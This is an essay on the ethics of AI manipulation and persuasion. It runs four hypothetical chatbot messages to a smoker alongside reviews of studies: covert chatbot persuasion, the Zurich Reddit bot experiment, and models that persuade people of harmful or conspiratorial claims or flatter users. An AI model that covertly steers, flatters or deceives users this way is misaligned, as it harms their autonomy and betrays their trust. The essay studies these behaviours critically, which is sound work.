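The second reply raises a difficulty. If hiding an influence on purpose were enough to make it manipulation, a doctor who preferred her patient not to notice the change in her voice would be manipulating him. To avoid that conclusion, defenders of the view have to say that she is not exploiting a weakness. But then they must decide which unnoticed effects exploit people's weaknesses and which help them think. People who judge manipulation by its effect on reasoning face much the same question.

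The first reply raises a different problem for AI. When GPT-4 defended its recommendations to consultants with more statistics and then with flattery, apparently nobody had planned it. If manipulation requires somebody to intend the concealment, it is unclear who the manipulator was. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving intention out of their definition. Susser and colleagues could perhaps say that a developer who learns of such behavior, and keeps it because it helps sales, now intends it. That would not cover behavior the developer has never noticed.

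### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hidden influence worries people partly because they can't guard against something they haven't noticed. For the same reason, it might be powerful. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this possibility in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people.

They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

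The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

But the groups did not get equal amounts of persuasion. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so a participant who used it for recipes and spreadsheets might have seen few or none of its arguments. The open conversation presented the arguments directly. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether a covert argument is weaker than an open one of the same length. The experiment measures the total effect of a covert strategy in everyday use, which is more important for many purposes.

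Some of that difference in exposure probably depends on secrecy. A chatbot that kept steering conversations about recipes towards economic policy would deliver more arguments, but its users would soon notice. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli similarly argues that the persuasion seen in experiments has not appeared outside them.

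Covert influence can be much stronger when people have asked for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. Martin's situation is closer to that experiment. A shift of a single percentage point could also decide a close vote if a widely used chatbot moved everyone in the same direction, though the economic policy experiment covered only one policy.

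A small effect also does not settle whether covert persuasion is wrong. Susser and colleagues compare manipulating with deceiving. A liar who fails to convince people has lied but has not deceived them, and a hidden influence that has no effect on someone's decision has not manipulated them. By this standard, the covert chatbot manipulated few participants, or manipulated many of them very slightly.

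Because such effects are hard to trace in individuals, Susser and colleagues also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That definition may not cover covert persuasion if it usually fails, since a reasonable person who had read the experiment might expect it to have little effect. A simpler objection applies whether or not the persuasion succeeds. People using a chatbot for their own purposes would generally want to know that it was also meant to change their politics, and a deployer who conceals this takes away their chance to object or leave.

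By contrast, the open conversation had a much larger effect, but it can't be criticized for concealing its purpose. The size of a message's effect is therefore a poor guide to whether its influence was hidden.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich hid much more in their test on r/changemyview, where GPT-4o outperformed nearly all human users at changing minds. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and that the researchers reviewed comments for harmful content before posting them. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, they posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which had 3.8 million members.

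The researchers did not tell members that a machine was writing the comments or that members were taking part in an experiment. They also posted under false identities. Besides the trauma counsellor, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The arguments were tailored to members using their posting histories, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*. Members learned of all this only after the study ended.

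The researchers did not hide their attempt to persuade, since members post there to have their views challenged. That may be why the comments did so well while the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment had little effect.

The moderators objected to the use of AI itself. *Zurich Uni’s secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors’ opinions* reports that they called the forum "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI". They were open to research and had helped more than a dozen academic teams. 404 Media adds that they found an earlier OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum. That experiment did not try to influence members.

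Reddit said it had not known about the Zurich project. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the project "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the results would not be published. It stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports.

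In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Susser and colleagues accept that a good enough cause, such as saving a kidnapping victim, can justify manipulation. Knowing how well AI persuades people who don't realise they are reading AI-generated text is a real benefit, and a study with informed volunteers could not have measured quite the same thing. The researchers' need to invent a sexual assault survivor is much less clear.

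The case is strong evidence that people resent this kind of concealment, but it does not show exactly what they resent. The experiment combined hidden machine authorship with lies about personal experience and research without consent. A human researcher who had done only the last two would also have caused an outcry. A better test of the moderators' principle would be an AI account that made honest arguments and offered no life story. Susser and colleagues could still object to such an account, because members of a forum for people reasonably assume that people are replying. But if an argument would have persuaded a member just as much under an AI label, hiding the label did little to change that member's mind.

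### The verdict on Martin's messages

Version A is not manipulation. Martin knows he is talking to a chatbot, and he learns from the first sentence who is selling the programme, so he can discount the message as much as he likes.

The view applies more fully to version B than a view that looks only at the evidence and argument. The deployer's commission resembles the alcohol industry's bribe, since Martin would probably assume that a chatbot answering his question had no stake in the answer. If the deployer deliberately kept quiet about the commission and the omission made Martin trust the message more, the deployer manipulated him, even though every claim was true and the programme may help him. If the deployer never thought to mention the commission, Susser and colleagues would have to conclude that it did not manipulate him. Some people will also doubt that the influence was hidden, because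 Martin could see all the evidence that moved him. Belohrad's version handles this objection better, since the deployer concealed a motive.

Version C comes out better on this view than when judged by its effect on reasoning. Martin can easily tell that the message is meant to get him to join and that it uses his daughter to make him feel guilty. The message doesn't mention the charity, but the charity wants what he would expect the sender to want. Susser and colleagues would therefore say that he acted under open pressure, and perhaps for a poor reason. But if the chatbot made up the claim that his daughter lies awake, and the deployer meant it to, the message deceived him, and Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation.

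Version D is manipulation. It looks like reassurance, so Martin may not realise that it is meant to persuade him, and he does not know that the sender profits from each packet he buys. It also exploits his wish to put off quitting. The deployer wrote the instructions for this purpose, so the concealment was intentional. The verdict would be less certain if a model had learned the same soothing manner in training without anyone asking for it.

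## The view that benevolence towards the recipient makes the difference

The charity behind version C and the cigarette seller behind version D both keep quiet about themselves, but the charity wants Martin to live and the seller wants him to keep buying cigarettes. Many people would say this difference in motive matters more than the concealment. On their view, influence is legitimate when it benefits the recipient and manipulative when it benefits the sender but harms the recipient.

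### Who gains and who pays

The simplest version of this view comes from linguistics. Anne Reboul, who has written on how language evolved, calls communication persuasion if the speaker benefits and the hearer either benefits too or loses nothing, and manipulation if only the speaker benefits and the hearer is left worse off. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (Garassino, Masia and colleagues, 2024) applies her distinction to AI-generated political texts.

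The speaker doesn't have to be selfless. A dentist who persuades a patient to get a filling earns a fee, but the patient also benefits by keeping the tooth.

Suppose the programme in version B costs £200, of which the deployer gets £40 as commission. Suppose also that Martin spends £12 a day on cigarettes, or £4,380 a year, and that the programme raises his chance of stopping this year from 5% to 15%. The extra ten percentage points save him an expected £438 in the first year (0.10 × £4,380), so he comes out £238 ahead even if we ignore his health. Martin and the deployer both gain, which makes version B persuasion.

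If the programme raised his chance by only two points, he would pay £200 to save about £88, and the same message would be manipulation. On money alone, he breaks even at about 4.6 points. Counting the value of extra years of life would lower that threshold a lot, so even a fairly weak programme might be worth paying for.

For version D, suppose the reassuring message cuts Martin's chance of stopping on his own from 5% to 1%, and the seller makes £1 a day from him. The seller's expected gain over the year is about £15 (0.04 × £365). Martin's expected loss is about £175, plus whatever harm the smoking does to his health. He also feels better that evening, but that hardly makes up for the rest.

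The size of the commission doesn't affect how much Martin gains or loses unless it raises the price. On this view, version B would still be persuasion even if the deployer hid a commission of £150, so anyone who thinks the secrecy was the problem will find the view too lenient.

What we compare the message with also matters. If a free stop-smoking service worked just as well, version B would leave Martin £200 worse off than he could have been. 85% of the people who join the programme will still be smoking at the end of the year. If we judged the message by what happened to each of them, the same message would have persuaded the ones who stopped and manipulated the ones who didn't. Judging it by expected results is more sensible, but someone then has to estimate them, and the seller often has the best data.

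### Hidden assumptions in political texts

Garassino and colleagues counted presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. "John has stopped smoking" takes for granted that John used to smoke, and so does "John hasn't stopped smoking". When the Italian politician Nicola Zingaretti spoke of getting the country "back on track", he took for granted that it had gone off track. Hearers tend to process presuppositions less thoroughly than open claims, so a speaker can use them to slip in an opinion without arguing for it. Garassino and colleagues call a presupposition potentially manipulative if its content is questionable, and they did not try to measure harm to the hearer.

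One study compared eight speeches by four French and Italian politicians with eight that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the same politicians' names. On average, ChatGPT's texts contained more questionable presuppositions, possibly because it kept repeating slogans such as "we must build our future". A follow-up, *ChatGPT for President!* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025), also found many such presuppositions in ChatGPT-4's speeches. That model relied on stock phrases and was less inventive than the politicians.

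It is hard to say how hearing that we must build our future harms anyone. A speech does harm voters if it wins support for a policy that hurts them, but the parties usually disagree about whether the policy would. The counts are better evidence of how a text avoids scrutiny than of whom it harms.

### Motive, outcome and indifference

"Benevolent" can describe a sender's motive or a message's effect, and the two can differ. An aunt who urges a smoker to buy a useless herbal remedy means well, but her advice wastes his money. Reboul's distinction doesn't cover this case neatly, because he loses money and she gains nothing. Most people would call it bad advice, which suggests they care about motive as well as outcome.

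The deployer in version B, by contrast, does Martin some good but sends the message for the commission. It probably has nothing against him and would be glad if he stopped smoking. But it is indifferent, because it would send the same message even if the programme were useless. Many commercial senders are probably like this.

### Klenk's account

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) bases an account of manipulation on indifference to the recipient's reasons rather than to their welfare. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and its method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the recipient.

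To apply Klenk's account, we first check that the influence has a goal, since accidental influence doesn't count. Then we ask why the sender chose this method. A doctor who shows a patient a scan because it reveals why the patient needs an operation is not manipulating him. A fraudster who texts a mother while posing as her child in distress is manipulating her, and on this account that is because he would have used any method that worked. It doesn't matter whether he specifically wanted her to believe something false.

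Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness. He switched to "indifference" because manipulators often plan with great care, and are careless only about whether their victims get good reasons. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one.

The account suits AI because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. Suppose a website owner lets software test different designs and automatically keep whichever sells most. The winning design may make it hard to cancel a subscription. The owner didn't mean to trap anyone, but was indifferent to how the design worked.

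Klenk goes further and allows "aim" to mean function. A "watch next" button on a video site has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not the software wants anything. We can therefore ask whether a chatbot's replies have the function of giving people reasons without first settling whether the chatbot has motives.

Klenk acknowledges that this raises a problem. If language models simply produce likely text, they may always be indifferent to reasons, which would make every reply manipulative, even a correct recipe. The best answer is probably to look at what developers and deployers selected for. A model that gives accurate answers because its developer rewarded accuracy is not indifferent in the same way as a model rewarded for sales.

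Klenk's definition of a manipulator can also cover the sender of an honest message. Suppose the company in version A tested ten messages, found that admitting the relapse rate sold the most places, and chose that message purely because it worked. The company would meet the definition, even though Martin got every reason he needed. Calling it a manipulator seems wrong, or at least seems to be a criticism of the company rather than of what it did to Martin.

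### The same words from different senders

Klenk doubts that anyone could identify manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

Suppose Martin, a smoker, reads this advice about a programme for quitting: "Join this week. Most people who put it off never start." The claim is true. A public health service might write this because it has looked at the figures and wants him to stop smoking, while a company might write it because its sales quarter ends on Friday. The two cases differ only in the sender's motive. The words, the price and Martin's prospects are the same, so he stands to gain or lose the same amount whoever sends it.

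The motive still matters to Martin, although some people will say it is none of his business. It affects what each sender would have written if the facts had been different. If waiting had turned out to be harmless, the health service would have dropped the second sentence and the company would probably have kept it. Martin can therefore rely on the health service to tell him the truth about waiting, but he was lucky that the company did.

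Klenk suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a gap between them as a sign of indifference. This is easier with a chatbot than with a person because we can run the chatbot again. For instance, we could describe a smoker who has already failed the same programme three times and see whether the chatbot still recommends it. There is already evidence of this problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs in ordinary advice chats.

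### Manipulating people for their own good

If manipulation always leaves the recipient worse off overall, nobody can be manipulated for their own good. Version C casts doubt on this claim. Martin has a miserable evening but a much better chance of a long life, so on the cost-and-benefit account the charity merely persuaded him. Many people would still feel that it manipulated him. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target.

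Anne Barnhill gives self-interest a smaller role. Like Noggle, she defines manipulation by the faulty mental states it produces, but she adds that these states must either typically be against the person's interests or probably be so in the circumstances. Because she includes states that are typically against a person's interests, her definition covers some cases that turn out well. Undeserved guilt usually does people no good, so inducing it in Martin could still be manipulation even if it happened to help him.

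A paternalist, who thinks it is sometimes right to steer people for their own good, can accept that version C is manipulation and still defend it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more careers to choose from. The student lost some control over one decision but gained a good deal over later ones. The defence may be stronger in Martin's case, since he asked about stopping and the addiction stands in his way.

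Doing nothing can also be a failing. Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice, describes an opposite vice in people who withhold useful advice or let a drunk guest drive home. A chatbot that refused to recommend anything to Martin, to avoid influencing him, might fail him in the same way.

Massimo Renzo replies that paternalistic manipulators still use people as a means. They may want you to achieve your own goal, but they have made it their project instead of leaving you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Martin might want to stop smoking but also want to wait until after a stressful month at work, or to hear the relapse rate first, and Version C doesn't allow for either.

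Renzo's reply seems right about Martin, who asked a question and was pushed, but it is less convincing when people ask to be pushed. Klenk mentions that some users may willingly adopt health assistants that use manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether this is acceptable. If Martin had set up an app to shame him every time he bought a packet, he would have chosen both the goal and the method, and the app would not seem to impose anything on him.

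Paternalism also looks riskier when a chatbot does it. A friend who plays on Martin's guilt knows him and can see how he takes it. A charity's chatbot might send the same kind of message to thousands of people, and the guilt that gets Martin to join could be dangerous for a smoker with severe depression. Even if the average benefit were large, a few people could be badly harmed. The charity's good intentions are not enough, because it also has to be right about what is good for people it has never met.

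### Whose benevolence counts

With a chatbot, we can ask about the motives of the deployer, the developer or the model itself. Much of the early research on AI and manipulation was about people who use AI to manipulate others. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked instead at systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it. They sorted definitions of manipulation by four features:

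- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. A video recommender that its developer rewards for watch time, for example, might gain by drawing people into a long series that they finish only because they have already put hours into it.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
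- **Covertness.** This is the hiddenness in Susser and colleagues' definition, treated as a matter of degree.
- **Harm.** On one definition they discuss, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it.

An incentive is not enough for intent, because a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues review a proposal by Henry Ashton that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Checking this requires access to what the system predicts, which is hard to get for a language model. Carroll and colleagues stress that they are not making claims about machine minds or excusing designers, who are still responsible for making systems safe.

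They also explain why harm is difficult to judge. Comparing people with how they were before treats every change as harmful, including learning something from the news. Comparing them with how they would have been without the system requires deciding what "without" means, just as judging Martin's programme requires deciding whether to compare it with a free one or with nothing. And some systems ought to change people. Software that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe about maths, and would be useless otherwise.

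### Persuasion that nobody requested

Carroll and colleagues had little data on language models. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, have since audited how five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, talk to people who only want information or advice. The researchers generated 6,000 conversations with simulated users, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Another model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies.

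When nobody had told the models to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions. But the most common technique, found in 68.9% of the models' replies, was an appeal to logic. Encouragement also counted, and appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, so a kind and competent nurse would score highly on this test. Poungpeth and colleagues say that a technique's presence doesn't make a message persuasive, and warn that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

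A less prominent result is more relevant to benevolence. The researchers also told the models to be as persuasive as possible, and the share of replies that invited users to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%, while selective framing became much more common. Someone who cares whether you have good reasons will often ask you to think it over, so this looks like a shift towards the indifference that Klenk describes. The instruction came from the researchers, as it would come from a deployer in ordinary use.

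### Counting attempts

Researchers can count a model's attempts to persuade, though they can't observe its motives. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) define an attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. They count attempts because a message that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable, and because testing whether a chatbot can talk real people into violence would be unethical.

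In one test, researchers instruct a model to persuade a simulated user who firmly disagrees with a claim. The 600 claims range from harmless facts to incitement to murder. A second model judges whether each reply tries to persuade the user, and it agreed with the majority verdict of three human researchers on 84% of a sample.

Every model tried to persuade users of the harmless claims. On the most harmful ones, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, although it always refused when the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini suggested that hitting strangers with a wrench might be a "wake-up call" for society. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a 2026 update from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that recent GPT and Claude models hardly ever complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost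 any request.

These counts are useful for finding out what a model will agree to do, but they are a weak measure of intent, because the researchers chose the goal when they told the models to persuade. We also can't infer goodwill from an attempt alone, since urging someone to quit smoking and urging them to join a terrorist group both count as attempts and differ only in topic.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, removed the instruction to persuade. They further trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 1,000 arguments for harmless positions, leaving out any that used false claims. Its unprompted attempts to persuade people of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%, and its attempts on the most harmful topics rose from zero to 4%. This was a single training run on one small model, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

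A developer could easily do something like this by accident. For example, a shopping assistant trained to recommend products might start arguing for conspiracy theories, even though nobody involved wished users any harm. If manipulation required a bad motive, this would not be manipulation. We could still ask whether the developer took enough care, which is one approach the encyclopedia considers for systems that become manipulative unintentionally.

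A model may not be consistently well or ill disposed towards the recipient. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cites a study by Zaman and colleagues that tested six models in six situations. How the models ranked for manipulation in one situation barely predicted how they ranked in another (the average correlation was 0.055), and Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. Six models is a small sample, but the result counts against calling a model benevolent because it behaved well in a single test.

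For most purposes, then, it makes sense to ask about the motives of the party whose choices explain the message's wording. If a deployer wrote instructions to keep smokers smoking, its motives matter most. If the problem comes from training, we should look at the developer's motives. The developer's goodwill can also make up for the deployer's lack of it, because a model trained to refuse harmful persuasion might decline to write version D.

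### Martin's four messages

Version A is persuasion. The company makes a sale, and on the invented numbers Martin gains too. We don't know whether the company cares about him, but its message includes the price and the relapses, which a sender interested only in sales would probably have left out. So the message also looks acceptable on Klenk's account.

Version B is also persuasion if we go by costs and benefits, because the programme is worth more to Martin than it costs him. But the deployer isn't benevolent. The commission gives Martin a reason to check the advice elsewhere. On Klenk's account, the deployer manipulated him if it left out the commission because mentioning it would lose sign-ups, even though the rest of the message gives him good reasons.

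People who care about benevolence will disagree about version C. The charity meant well and Martin is better off, so the message counts as persuasion whether benevolence is judged by motive or by outcome. Klenk would probably call it manipulation, because the charity seems to have chosen the line about his daughter for its effect and gave him no evidence about the programme he had asked about. A paternalist could agree that the message is manipulative and still think the charity was right to send it.

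Version D is manipulation however we understand benevolence. The seller profits, Martin loses money and his health suffers, and the seller chose the reassurance because it keeps Martin buying. If the chatbot's soothing manner had come from training rather than the seller's choice, Martin would be harmed and the seller would profit just the same. A seller who noticed the effect on sales and left the chatbot running would be, at best, indifferent to Martin's welfare.

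## What dissonance and consonance in the recipient do and do not show

Version C leaves Martin wretched even though it comes from a charity that wants him to live, while the seller who profits from his smoking cheers him up with Version D. So we can also ask whether we can use the state a message produces in its reader to judge if the message is manipulative.

The terms "dissonance" and "consonance" come from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He meant it to explain changes of attitude, not to judge persuaders, so anyone who uses dissonance or consonance to identify manipulation is adding their own moral criterion.

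### From conflict to relief

Festinger uses "cognition" to mean anything a person knows or thinks about the world or themselves, including their opinions, feelings and actions. Two cognitions are dissonant when one would lead the person to expect the opposite of the other. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) gives the example of a man who stands unprotected in the rain and finds that he isn't getting wet. Because people's expectations differ, a failed exam may be dissonant for a confident student and consonant for one who expected to fail.

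The conflict causes discomfort, which Festinger compares to hunger because it drives people to get rid of it. But he thinks dissonance is harder to satisfy, since people can almost always find something to eat and may be unable to change a habit or an opinion. A smoker who learns that smoking could kill him has several ways out:

- He can stop smoking.
- He can change his belief and decide that the evidence is weak.
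- He can add a justification, such as that smoking keeps his weight down.
- He can play the matter down, which psychologists call trivialisation. Everybody dies of something.
- He can dismiss the source, because doctors always exaggerate.

A smoker can reduce dissonance by quitting or by rationalising, but only quitting makes him healthier. *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* reports a survey of 186 people in which smokers knew as many facts about the effects of smoking as everyone else, but agreed with more rationalisations for it. Smokers rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than non-smokers rated theirs, but lower than the average smoker's. These results fit dissonance theory, but they also fit the possibility that people who rationalise easily are less likely to give up smoking.

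The theory includes a rough formula for how much dissonance someone feels. In Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, total dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is everything that conflicts with a given cognition and C is everything that fits it.

Suppose the danger to Martin's health weighs 6 against his smoking and his enjoyment weighs 2 in favour. The formula gives a dissonance of 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. If he also comes to believe that he can stop whenever he likes, and this weighs 4, his dissonance falls to 6 / (6 + 6), or 0.5. He feels better, but he is in as much danger as before. Nobody can measure such weights in a real smoker, but the formula predicts whether a new belief should raise or lower his discomfort.

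### The $1 and $20 experiment

The formula implies that paying people a large sum to say something they don't believe should change their minds less than paying them a small one, because the large sum is itself a good reason for having said it.

To test this, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave 71 male students at Stanford an hour of very dull work. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the researchers, that the tasks were great fun. A control group did the tasks but told nobody about them.

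Finally, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group, significantly higher than in either of the others. According to the theory, the students paid $20 could tell themselves that they had lied for the money, while those paid $1 lacked that excuse and reduced their discomfort by deciding that the work hadn't been so bad.

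Festinger also describes an experiment by Arthur Cohen, who paid people between 50 cents and $10 to write essays against their own opinions. The less he paid them, the more their opinions moved towards what they had written.

If this is right, pressure changes beliefs most when it is only just enough to get people to act. A café can get customers to praise its coffee by paying them well, but if it offers them only a biscuit, they may also come to believe the praise and would say that they had made up their own minds. This is close to the hidden influence that worries Susser and colleagues, although here the customers know about the biscuit.

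The experiment was small, however, with 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of those 11 were suspicious, some refused the money, and two told the woman that the tasks were boring. People who resist telling a lie are probably less likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect.

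### After a choice

Dissonance can also follow a free choice, because the chosen option has faults and the rejected one has attractions. Jon Jecker, also at Stanford, asked high school girls to rate 12 hit records and then choose one of two they had rated as moderately attractive. Girls who received only the record they chose then rated it higher than before and the other one lower. Those who received both records, or did not yet know whether they would, showed no systematic change.

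Dissonance makes it harder to judge a message by asking recipients about it later. Suppose Martin pays £200 for a non-refundable programme that a chatbot recommended. He may come to think well of both the programme and the chatbot partly because he has paid. His satisfaction would then be weak evidence that the chatbot had treated him fairly.

### A replication in 39 laboratories

Most later researchers varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. Someone who freely agrees to argue against their own view cannot blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their mind more.

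Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each condition and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

Nearly all the laboratories used the same topic, a rise in the students' own tuition fees. Some students had to write arguments for the rise. Others had the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. The table gives each group's average answers.

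| | Argued for the rise, free to refuse | Argued for the rise, told to | Wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Supported the rise afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who felt freer to refuse did not change their minds more. Arguing for the rise had a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and nearly half of the apparent change also occurred among students who had written about something else.

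Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and uncomfortable. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up supporting the rise least, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort had changed the students' attitudes. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Irving Janis and Bert King proposed that explanation in the 1950s for people who improvised speeches against their own opinions.

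Some dissonance researchers objected that even the students who were told to write felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies reported support for the theory even though people in the same position had felt freer still. They agree that their result does not disprove the theory, since they tested only one method. Their more serious complaint is that the theory allows so many ways of reducing dissonance that it risks becoming impossible to refute. For example, people who don't change their minds may have reduced their dissonance by trivialising the matter instead.

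The discomfort therefore seems real, but it is much less certain that it changes beliefs. So we can't assume that a chatbot that makes someone uncomfortable has gained any control over what they think. In Google DeepMind's experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success at persuading people. A chatbot that got its users to write out arguments for a product might do better, though judging by these figures, probably not by much.

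### Two opposite tests

No published theory seems to combine dissonance, consonance and benevolence in a single test for manipulation. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues mentions cognitive biases and misrepresented information but not dissonance. But people could easily build a test on Festinger's ideas, and could do so in two opposite ways.

One could treat discomfort as the sign of manipulation. On this view, a manipulator makes people feel guilty, afraid or left out and then offers them relief, while an honest persuader shows them how a proposal fits what they already care about. This test explains what is wrong with many tactics, such as a countdown clock on a shopping site or a coach shaming a client about her weight. If people are easier to deceive when a message contradicts their beliefs, the test may also protect them when they are most vulnerable.

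But bad news is uncomfortable too. A doctor who tells a patient that his lump is cancer causes far more distress than a countdown clock does. A defender could answer that persuasion needs to fit only people's values, and that the diagnosis fits the patient's wish to stay alive even though it clashes with his belief that he is well. This is a sensible revision, but it would also accept fraud that appeals to good values, such as a fake earthquake charity that appeals to its victims' generosity.

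The opposite test treats easy agreement as the warning sign. People who hear only what they already think have no chance to correct their mistakes, so an honest adviser must sometimes make them uncomfortable. If recipients can accept a message without adjusting at all, its sender may be using their beliefs instead of examining them. This test catches flattery, which the discomfort test would miss.

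People often agree easily with a claim because it is true, or because they thought about it years ago. Disturbing messages aren't especially honest either. A video claiming that the government is poisoning the water would upset anyone who believed it. A developer who treated easy agreement as a sign of manipulation might also build a chatbot that contradicted its users to seem trustworthy, which would annoy them without making the chatbot more accurate.

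A message can be both dissonant and consonant, but both tests require it to be one or the other. "You told me you want to see your children grow up, and smoking makes that less likely" conflicts with what a smoker does but fits what he wants. In the table below, a message counts as dissonant if it unsettles the recipient's present beliefs or habits.

| | Benevolent sender | Indifferent or hostile sender |
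|---|---|---|
| **Dissonant message** | A chatbot gives a conspiracy believer evidence that the theory is false | A fraudster tells a mother that her child is in trouble and needs money |
| **Consonant message** | A nurse tells a patient who has gone a week without smoking that he is doing well | A chatbot assures a user that he was right in a quarrel because agreement keeps him coming back |

Neither test separates the two columns. The chatbot that corrects a false belief fails the discomfort test along with the fraudster, while the flatterer passes. The nurse and the flatterer both fail the agreement test, which the fraudster passes. These cases are invented or simplified, but researchers have studied two of the four combinations in some detail.

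### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known case of dissonant persuasion with a benevolent aim is a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. About 2,200 Americans took part. Those who believed a conspiracy theory named it, explained in their own words why they believed it, and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

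Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, reproduce the instructions the chatbot followed in writing its 1.4 million words. A single paragraph specified which theory the person believed and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model was to persuade them "based on their own reasoning" and let them reflect on their beliefs.

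Judging from the transcripts, the model often seems to have done this sympathetically. It asked open questions, affirmed what people said, reflected it back to them and summarised it. Counsellors use these techniques in motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change, but nobody had told the model to use them. The conversations were dissonant in content but often consonant in manner, which is another reason to doubt that one label can describe a whole exchange.

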